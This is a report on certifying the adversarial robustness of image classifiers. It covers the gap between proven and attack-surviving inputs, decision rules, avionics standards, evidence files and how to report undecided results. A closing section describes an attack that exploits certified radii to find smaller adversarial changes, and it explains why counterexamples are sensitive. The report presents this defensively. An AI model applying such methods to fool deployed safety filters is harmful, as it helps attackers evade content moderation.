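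The first release of the draft guidance will leave out the most critical functions. Aviation assigns design assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the release covers only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. They add that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. This matters for the verification gap because a developer could follow a sound process, run a good verifier and document everything, yet still have half of the inputs undecided.

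| Rule | Threshold for robustness | Maximum gap | Rule for undecided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | the user sets it | none | names the outcome, but its introduction does not say how to count it |
| AI Act, Article 15 | "appropriate" | none | none |
| EASA concept paper | the applicant proposes it | none | none |
| ForMuLA | none, as a research project | none | none |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | none in its published outline | none in its published outline | none in its published outline |

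### Accept, reject or undecided

A testing laboratory faces a similar problem when it checks whether a steel pin is at least 10 mm long. It cannot measure the length exactly, so it reports an interval around the reading. Two guides explain how to decide from such an interval whether an item meets a limit: JCGM 106 (2012), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, and ILAC-G8 (2019), from the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation.

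A cautious version of the rule accepts the pin only if the whole interval is above the limit and rejects it only if the whole interval is below. With an uncertainty of 0.02 mm either way, a reading of 10.03 mm passes, 9.97 mm fails, and 10.01 mm does neither because its interval includes the limit.

A certifier can judge a model by an interval for its robust accuracy. The interval runs from the share of inputs proven safe to the share that survive attack, widened at both ends to allow for sampling error. The model passes if the bottom of the interval meets the requirement and fails if the top is below it. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

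A certifier would have no basis for issuing the "conditional pass" that ILAC-G8 allows laboratories to report. A laboratory can report one for a pin that measures 10.01 mm against a 10 mm minimum because measurement errors have a known distribution centred on the reading, which makes the pin probably long enough. The gap between approximate and exact robustness bounds has no such distribution.

The rule also does not need a maximum gap. Sampling error aside, a model with 65% of inputs proven safe meets a 60% requirement whether the other 35% are undecided or broken. A certifier who also capped the gap, which is the undecided share, at 10% could reject that model only because a weak attack left too many inputs undecided, then approve it after a stronger attack broke most of them.

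Testing laboratories set the rule for deciding whether a result passes before they measure. Their standard, ISO/IEC 17025, requires them to agree on this rule with the customer unless the specification already contains one. An AI certifier should likewise fix the perturbation budget, the share of inputs that must be proven robust and the confidence level before testing. If a vendor sees the results first, it can propose a requirement just below the share it has managed to prove robust.

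### A worked case with 1,000 inputs

Suppose a certifier draws 1,000 inputs at random from those the product is likely to receive. A sound verifier proves 640 of them safe. Attacks fail on 700, including those 640. The other 60 of the 700 are undecided, so the verification gap is 6 percentage points.

The certifier then calculates a lower limit for the proven share and an upper limit for the surviving share, each with 95% confidence:

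0.640 − 1.645 · √(0.640 · 0.360/1000) = 0.615

0.700 + 1.645 · √(0.700 · 0.300/1000) = 0.724

The interval is therefore about 61.5% to 72.4%. Of its 10.9 points, 6 come from the verification gap and 4.9 from sampling.

The factor is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96 because each limit has to guard against an error in only one direction. The lower limit keeps the chance of accepting a model that falls short of the requirement to about 5%, and the upper limit does the same for rejecting a model that meets it. Only one of these mistakes is possible for any given model.

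The table compares this rule with decisions based on one end of the interval, after the same allowance for sampling error.

| Requirement | Proofs alone | Attacks alone | Whole interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | pass | pass | pass |
| 65% | fail | pass | undecided |
| 75% | fail | fail | fail |

The rules give different results only at 65%. At that level, a certifier who looks only at proofs rejects the model and one who looks only at attacks approves it, but neither has the evidence to justify the decision.

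In the 65% case, more proofs could allow the certifier to pass the model, but more attacks on the same inputs could not justify rejecting it. If the verifier proved 35 of the 60 undecided inputs safe, the proven share would rise to 67.5% and its lower limit to just over 65%, so the model would pass. If attacks broke all 60, 640 inputs would still survive, and the upper limit on the surviving share would be 66.5%, still above 65%. To reject the model, the certifier would then need a larger sample, of about 6,200 inputs if the surviving share stayed at 64%.

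A requirement of 62% would be undecided for a different reason. The proven share of 64% exceeds it, but the lower confidence limit on that share is only 61.5%. The certifier can resolve this by testing more inputs. About 1,560 in total would be enough if the proven share stayed at 64%, even if the verifier never settled another undecided case.

A certifier should identify which source of uncertainty is preventing a decision before asking for more work. It also has to limit how often a vendor can try again on a fresh sample. A model just below the requirement has up to a 5% chance of passing on one sample, but up to about a 23% chance of passing on at least one of five. Running a sound verifier for longer on the same sample doesn't raise the chance of passing on that sample above 5%.

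### A minimum evidence file

A certifier can apply the rule only if the vendor supplies enough detail to check both ends of the interval. NASA (2024) has compiled evidence for assuring machine-learnt components in aircraft, and EASA lists robustness testing, performance monitoring and configuration control among the evidence it expects. The file below adds what a certifier needs to handle undecided inputs.

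| Entry | What the vendor records | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | norm, ε, limits on valid inputs, what the attacker knows and may try | the proof covers changes that no real attacker is limited to |
| Both bounds | proven and surviving shares of the same inputs | the vendor quotes whichever end looks better |
| Undecided count | number of undecided inputs and the best lower bound on each margin | readers take unproven inputs for unsafe ones, or ignore them |
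| Time limits | time per input and the hardware | nobody can tell a hard case from a short run |
| Test sampling | source of the inputs, method of selection, every sample tried | the vendor tests easy inputs or keeps trying until one sample passes |
| Tool versions | verifier, attacks, shared libraries and settings | nobody can trace the effect of a bug found later |
| Deployed build | weights, software, numerical precision, hardware, batch size | the proof describes a different program |
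| Checkable proofs | a counterexample for each broken input, and a proof file where the tool can write one | the certifier has to trust the verifier |
| Triggers for re-testing | changes that cancel all or part of the result | an old result stays attached to a new product |

The vendor should record the result for each input as well as the totals. In the worked case, 640 of the 1,000 inputs are proven robust and 60 are undecided. The other 300 might consist of 90 that the model mislabels without any attack and 210 with a counterexample. Checking that the four groups add up to 1,000 guards against the mismatched denominators that have made published gaps look too large. With the result for each input, a second auditor can run another verifier on only the 60 undecided inputs and add any new proofs to the total.

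A certifier can use the lower bound on each undecided margin, and how far that bound rose during the run, to decide which inputs should get more computing time. On one machine, the 60 undecided inputs take ten hours at ten minutes each and two months at a day each.

Tool versions matter because a narrow pass can depend on very few proofs. With 1,000 inputs and a 60% requirement, the model needs 626 proofs to pass and has 640, so it can lose 14. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT made errors in 3.4% of its answers. If the verifier gave false proofs at that rate, about 22 of the 640 would be wrong. At α,β-CROWN's error rate, the expected number would be well below one. When a result is this close, the certifier should require a proof checker, or at least a second verifier with separate code.

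The deployed build needs its own entry because a proof about the mathematical network may not hold for the program that runs. EASA's guidance has a similar requirement. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that applicants must document any transformation of the trained model into its operational form and show that it doesn't degrade the model's behaviour. If the hardware or software platform changes, applicants must also analyse which objectives to reassess.

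Different events affect different parts of the evidence:

- New weights cancel every proof and every attack result.
- New hardware, libraries or precision leave the mathematical proofs valid, but the vendor has to show again that they apply to the running program.
- A new attack can lower the upper bound, so the certifier should try it on the undecided inputs. It should also try it on the proven ones, as a check on the verifier and the build.
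- A bug in the verifier moves the affected inputs from proven to undecided until another tool proves them.
- A change in the inputs that the product receives requires a new sample.

In the worked case, the model's pass at 60% depends only on proofs, so a new attack can't reverse it unless one of those proofs is wrong or doesn't match the program. The certifier would have to review a pass based on attack tests alone whenever someone published a stronger attack.

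### How avionics treats tools and proofs

Certifiers of aircraft software already accept evidence from tools and mathematical proofs, under conditions that RTCA, a US standards body, published in 2011. DO-330 covers tool qualification, and DO-333 covers formal methods. Both supplement DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software.

Under DO-178C, a developer has to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. The five tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool that could insert an error into the aircraft's software, such as a compiler, needs TQL-1 for the most critical functions. A verifier can only miss errors that are already there, so it would usually need TQL-5. For functions at levels A and B, it would need TQL-4 if the developer also used its results to skip other checks.

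The exemption for checked output gives vendors a reason to supply checkable proofs, because if a separate program checks every proof, the vendor has to qualify only that program, not the verifier.

TQL-5 would be weak protection on its own. It requires the tool's user to specify what the tool must do and show by testing that it does so, but not to examine how its developers built it. Such tests could easily have missed the average-pooling bug in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, because both tools gave correct bounds for the most common settings. An AI certifier should therefore ask for a list of the layer types and settings the tests covered, and compare it with the layers in the product. Benchmarks with planted counterexamples would make good qualification tests for the same reason.

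DO-333 requires the applicant to express the requirement in a precise mathematical notation, justify every assumption and justify the soundness of the proof method. The applicant must also show that the results are correct and explain any discrepancies. Some tests on the target computer are still necessary, because a proof about a model of the software doesn't show that the software works on the actual hardware.

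An analysis that fails to prove a requirement earns no credit, and the applicant has to verify it another way. An AI certifier who calculates the lower bound should treat the 60 undecided inputs the same way.

The analogy with avionics is limited because robustness proofs cover less of the input space. In conventional software, one proof can show that a function meets its requirement for every permitted input. A certified accuracy of 64% on 1,000 test inputs consists of 640 separate proofs, each covering only the inputs close to one test input. ISO/IEC makes the same distinction between local and global properties, and notes that a local guarantee does not extend to other samples. The certifier has to use statistics to generalize from the 640 inputs to the ones the product will receive.

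Global proofs are possible for some networks with few inputs. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes engineers using the verifier Marabou on an aircraft collision-avoidance network. The analysis showed that the aircraft always turned away, as expected, from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Such a proof or counterexample is much closer to the evidence DO-333 was written for than the share of test images verified as robust.

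### Whether strict rules would exclude useful models

A certifier who insists on proofs will reject most large models. Cofer wrote in 2023 that complex networks could not yet meet the full set of assurance objectives, and that perception, one of machine learning's strengths, was the hardest function to verify. Verifiers have improved, but vision networks of ordinary size remain hard to verify.

An institution that approves only models that pass would exclude such a model whether it is labeled undecided or failed. Current tools would leave the network that leads the RobustBench leaderboard undecided at almost any requirement up to about 73%, so the institution would exclude it.

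A certifier can require less evidence where a failure would do less harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D, where the pilot makes the decision and a bad recommendation has little effect on safety. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results, and the two agreed on a means of compliance. Worst-case proofs against an attacker would add little for a function like this.

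A developer can also limit the harm by building a conventional system around the network. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which software assesses the routes planned by the network and by a backup planner, then selects one. The engineers tested it with a deliberately defective network. If the monitor and the backup are simple enough to verify, the aircraft's safety no longer depends on a proof about the network. This works only if the monitor can recognise a bad output. A monitor can check a planned route against the positions of other aircraft, but it may have no independent way to tell whether a photograph shows a stop sign.

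A third possibility is provisional approval for models that withstand strong attacks but can't be proven robust. This would keep useful products available, but it could also reward vendors for making models hard to verify. If the requirement is 75%, the model in the worked case fails because its upper limit is 72.4%. Now consider a rival model with no proofs, tested by its vendor with a weak attack that 80% of inputs survived. Its status would be undecided, so it could get provisional approval even though it may well be less robust than the model that failed.

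An institution that offers provisional approval should therefore run the attacks itself, including some designed for the particular model, and set an expiry date for the approval. It should also limit approval to uses where a successful attack would do limited harm or where a verified backup would contain it. If an attacker could use the model to cause serious harm and no other safeguard would prevent it, the certifier should refuse a model whose robustness is undecided, even if the model is useful. The objection is then about what would be lost by going without the model, and the institution can weigh that loss openly when it sets the requirement, before any vendor has submitted a product.

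## How to report the gap to people who rely on the result

The certifier's evidence file holds a result for every test input, but most buyers see only a sentence in a brochure or contract, which can easily leave out the undecided inputs. In the worked case, 60 of the 1,000 inputs stayed undecided, while a verifier proved 640 safe and the model failed on 300.

### From the verifier's log to the product page

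If a developer drops the 60 undecided cases as failed runs, the total falls to 940 and the proven share rises from 64% to 68%. Reporting only "64% proven safe" may lead readers to count the other 36% as unsafe, while "70% withstand attack" includes the 60 as safe. A sales team may then shorten any of these to "certified robust", which leaves out the share and the budget.

Some explanations of verification leave out undecided results. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes techniques that show that a property holds and "otherwise" return a counterexample. That is true of a complete verifier with unlimited time, and the survey adds that existing techniques handle only small networks or rely on approximation. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) also mentions only proofs and counterexamples, and says that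 a system proven correct "can be employed in real world safely". Its example is a proof that an automated financial adviser recommends low-risk portfolios to cautious clients, but such a proof would not show that the portfolios are good.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) sorts the features of an input, such as the pixels in an image of a digit, into those for which the verifier proves robustness, those for which it finds a harmful change, and a separate group of "unknowns". The same three groups work for a set of test inputs.

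Reports can also omit the perturbation budget, as some companies have done in differential privacy, another field that offers mathematical guarantees. Differential privacy adds random noise to data so that nobody can learn much about any one person from the result. The strength of the protection depends on a parameter also called ε, but smaller values mean stronger guarantees, the reverse of robustness proofs. *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy* (Smart, Sood and Vaccaro, 2022) quotes an Uber blog post in an excerpt that promises "strong and robust privacy assurances for individuals" but gives no ε. Apple at first kept its values secret, and researchers who reverse-engineered its software found much weaker protection than academics usually consider reasonable. Apple has since published the values, but with little to help readers interpret them. One of the inventors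 of differential privacy has proposed a public register where firms would report their ε, and a similar register of perturbation budgets would let buyers compare robustness claims.

### "Certified" and "guaranteed"

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses "certification" in its subtitle for algorithms that prove properties of neural networks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* describes a system "certified by a certification authority" and discusses verification and testing as ways to achieve that. A buyer who sees the word on a product page can't tell whether an authority approved the product or a program proved a property for some of its inputs.

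People also assume a seal covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which Houston and Taylor examined WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but it raised consumers' expectations of the products.

The word "guaranteed" is accurate only if the writer states what the guarantee covers. Cullen and colleagues, who warned of "security theater", want researchers to present certificates as limited assurances tied to a threat model, a perturbation bound and a data distribution. A vendor could replace "guaranteed robust" with "proven to keep the correct label on 640 of 1,000 test photographs if no colour value changes by more than 2 steps out of 255".

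### Whether a range makes readers dismiss the evidence

A vendor might object that publishing a range will lead readers to dismiss sound evidence. There seems to be no published experiment on how people read robustness certificates or verification gaps. Cullen and colleagues call for research on how the framing of certificates affects users. The best available evidence comes from other fields, so applying it to robustness is an inference.

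*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the most relevant experiments on ranges. Four were online, with 4,249 people in total, and one was a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first online experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

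The range had no significant effect on trust in the number, while the verbal warning lowered it by three quarters of a standard deviation. Across all four online experiments combined, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same in a survey of 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics.

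These results favour publishing numbers over vague warnings such as "results may vary". But they apply only partly to verification gaps, because most of the ranges tested came with a best estimate and a verification gap has none. In the third experiment, one group read that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000", with no central figure. They trusted the number less than people who saw no range, by about a third of a standard deviation. When the same range came with a central figure, it made no significant difference to trust. A vendor can't fix this by adding the midpoint of the gap, since nothing suggests that the true value lies there.

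Some loss of trust is reasonable. A buyer who has been told only the share of inputs that withstand attack should trust that figure less after learning that the share proven robust is far lower. A minority of people also react badly to any range. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, across several studies, 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

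Readers may also fail to notice how wide a range is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the uncertainty had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was, though the result came close to significance. They suggest that people had no context for judging whether a range was large. A buyer might likewise react the same to a gap of 6 points as to one of 45. Putting the requirement next to the range would help, for example "between 64% and 70% of the test inputs, against a requirement of 60%".

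### What people understand of a mathematical guarantee

The study by Tausch and colleagues is the closest to robustness certificates. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing an inheritance of €100,000 through an adviser. Three groups had an automated adviser: one with no assurance, one with a certificate from a well-known testing agency, and one described as "mathematically verified". A fourth group had a human adviser. Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly among the three automated advisers, although the median investment was €65,000 for the verified adviser and €50,000 for the other two. But people with the verified adviser felt they understood it better than those whose adviser had no assurance. The word "verified" may therefore make buyers more confident in their own understanding without making them trust the product more.

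Studies of differential privacy suggest that this confidence may be misplaced. *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments on the online labour platform Mechanical Turk. In the last one, 540 people read one of six descriptions and answered five questions about what it meant for them. The table gives the share of correct answers for three descriptions of the version of differential privacy in which a company collects the real data and adds noise later. Between 86 and 88 people read each one.

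| Question about | Text defines the technique | Text states what it means for privacy | Text follows the data from step to step |
|---|---|---|---|
| privacy from attackers | 19% | 87% | 51% |
| privacy from the company's employees | 28% | 41% | 48% |
| loss of accuracy | 27% | 14% | 49% |

The second text explicitly described the risk of a data breach, and its readers did very well on the question about attackers. They did no better than other readers on the loss of accuracy, which the text didn't explain. People seem to learn what a description states outright and to infer little else. If a report gives 640 proven and 700 surviving inputs without stating that 60 are undecided, many readers probably won't work that out.

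A poor description can also lead people to prefer the weaker of two guarantees. Differential privacy is stronger if each person's device adds noise to the data before sending it, because the company then never holds the real data. Yet when Xiong and colleagues gave people definitions of both versions, they agreed to share data in 54% of their choices under the weaker version and 50% under the stronger one. When the text said whether the protection depended on trusting the company, they agreed in 53% of choices under the weaker version and 59% under the stronger one. The study excluded anyone who failed a check question twice, so ordinary readers may do worse.

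Clearer wording does not always change what people do. Smart and colleagues surveyed two separate groups of 365 and then 308 people, each roughly representative of the US population. They asked participants for their real browsing histories but, without telling them, collected nothing. In the first survey, people thought they had understood the explanations well, but most answered at most one of four questions correctly. In the second, the researchers compared text adapted from Uber and Apple with their own plainer explanation, at three levels of protection. The Apple version gave "epsilon of 9", while the plainer one said that about 98 of 200 yes-or-no answers would change.

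Neither the wording nor the strength of the protection had a significant effect on willingness to share, and 76% of people kept the decision they had made before reading about it. With nine groups of about 34 people each, the survey could have missed a moderate effect, but a larger replication found none either. Many participants said they trusted the researchers or had nothing to hide. A company buying a classifier has more at stake and may read more carefully, but a certifier still shouldn't rely on a well-written report to stop people from using an unsafe product.

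### A form with three counts

A short reporting form can keep the undecided inputs visible. Suppose that the model in the worked case is a filter that an online marketplace uses to spot photographs of banned goods. Sellers of such goods have a reason to alter their photographs, and they can do it digitally, so small changes to the pixels are a realistic threat. The completed form might look like this:

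| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | every colour value of every pixel may change by up to 2 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest |
| Proven safe | 640 of 1,000 photographs |
| Shown breakable | 300 of 1,000: 90 that the filter mislabels unaltered, and 210 that it mislabels after a permitted change |
| Undecided | 60 of 1,000, after ten minutes of computing on each |
| Not tested | larger colour changes, cropping, rotation, added text |
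| The result lapses if | the supplier retrains the filter, or the marketplace starts to receive different kinds of photographs |
| The supplier must recheck it if | the software or hardware changes, or someone finds a bug in the verifier |

The three counts must add up to the number of photographs tested. Photographs with only a statistical guarantee need a separate line that gives the chance of error, because a buyer would otherwise assume they were proven robust.

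Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned in Communicating Differential Privacy to Data Subjects*, advise stating the implications of a guarantee explicitly and in concrete terms. For a perturbation budget, that could mean printing an original photograph beside a version altered as far as the budget allows, with a caption explaining that this is only one of the permitted changes. For an ℓ2 budget, the report should include at least two examples, one with a large change to a single colour value and one with a tiny change to every value.

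### One result for three readers

An engineer needs enough detail to reproduce the result and work on the undecided inputs:

> We tested build 4.2 on 1,000 photographs against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to ε = 2/255, with pixel values limited to [0, 1]. The model misclassified 90 photographs before any alteration. Of the rest, we proved that no allowed perturbation changes the classification of 640, and we found an attack that changes it for 210. The remaining 60 were undecided after 600 seconds each on one graphics processor. The log lists the verdict and best lower bound for each photograph, with tool versions and settings.

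This version can leave out the picture of the budget and the requirement, since the engineer is not deciding whether to approve the filter, but it needs to include the time limit and the verdict for each photograph.

An auditor has to compare the result with a requirement:

> The requirement, set before testing, is that at least 60% of photographs keep their correct label under any change of up to 2/255 per colour value. In a random sample of 1,000, the verifier proved that 640 keep their correct label, the filter failed on 300, and 60 are undecided. Allowing for sampling error, the share for future photographs lies between 61.5% and 72.4%, with 95% confidence in each limit. Build 4.2 meets the requirement on the hardware listed in the evidence file.

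The auditor's version can leave solver settings and individual bounds in the evidence file. It must include the sampling method and the date the institution set the requirement, because either could have biased the result.

A buyer needs to know what the filter can withstand:

> Testers checked the filter on 1,000 photographs to see whether slight colour changes, like those in the example pictured, could fool it. They proved that no such change can fool it on 640 of them. The filter got 300 wrong, 90 of them unaltered and 210 after a slight change. The testers could not determine whether a slight change could fool it on the remaining 60. Results on other photographs may differ by a few percentage points. The test did not cover cropping, rotation or added text, and its results no longer apply once the supplier retrains the filter.

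This version may omit the norm, the symbol ε, the confidence limits and the names of the tools. It still has to report the 60 undecided photographs and list the untested changes. If there is room for only one line, the supplier could write "Proven to withstand slight colour changes on 640 of 1,000 test photographs; 60 undecided", with a link to the full form. The supplier should use "certified" in that line only if an institution has approved the filter, and should then name the institution there.

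### What to keep from attackers

The engineer's log could help someone attack the filter. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses certificates to find smaller harmful changes. The attack moves the input beyond its certified radius, checks the radius at the new point and repeats until the label changes. The altered input then has its own certified radius, and every point within it keeps the wrong label, so the attacker can move back towards the original and make the change harder to notice.

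In the earlier example of a classifier that splits numbers at zero, the attacker first moves an input from −0.3 to 0.7, a change of 1. The certified radius at 0.7 is also 0.7, so in the second step the attacker can move the input back almost to zero, which cuts the total change to just over 0.3.

On CIFAR-10 models protected by randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5, the new attack changed images by a median ℓ2 distance of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for PGD. It took about a quarter of the time, and both methods succeeded on just over 90% of images. On ImageNet the medians were 1.14 and 2.05, but the new attack succeeded on 63% of images and PGD on 82%. The medians cover only successful attacks, so part of the new attack's larger advantage on ImageNet may come from failing on the harder images. Neither attack breaks a certificate, since every harmful change lies outside the certified region.

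The attack needs a certificate for each point it visits. A printed list of radii for 1,000 test photographs would supply only the first certificate, and only for attacks that start from those photographs. A live service that returns a certificate with every answer poses the greater risk. Hiding the radius isn't enough, because an attacker can calculate it from the vote shares and the noise level. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend releasing only the predicted label. They acknowledge that a determined attacker could still, with more effort, train a substitute model and attack that.

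Counterexamples are more sensitive than certificates, because each of the 210 altered photographs is a working attack on the filter. An attacker could also use the list of 60 undecided photographs to choose where to search. The supplier can publish the form, since its three counts don't identify any photographs, and give the log and the counterexamples to the auditor in confidence. Buyers can't check the counts themselves under this arrangement, so the published form should name the auditor who checked them.
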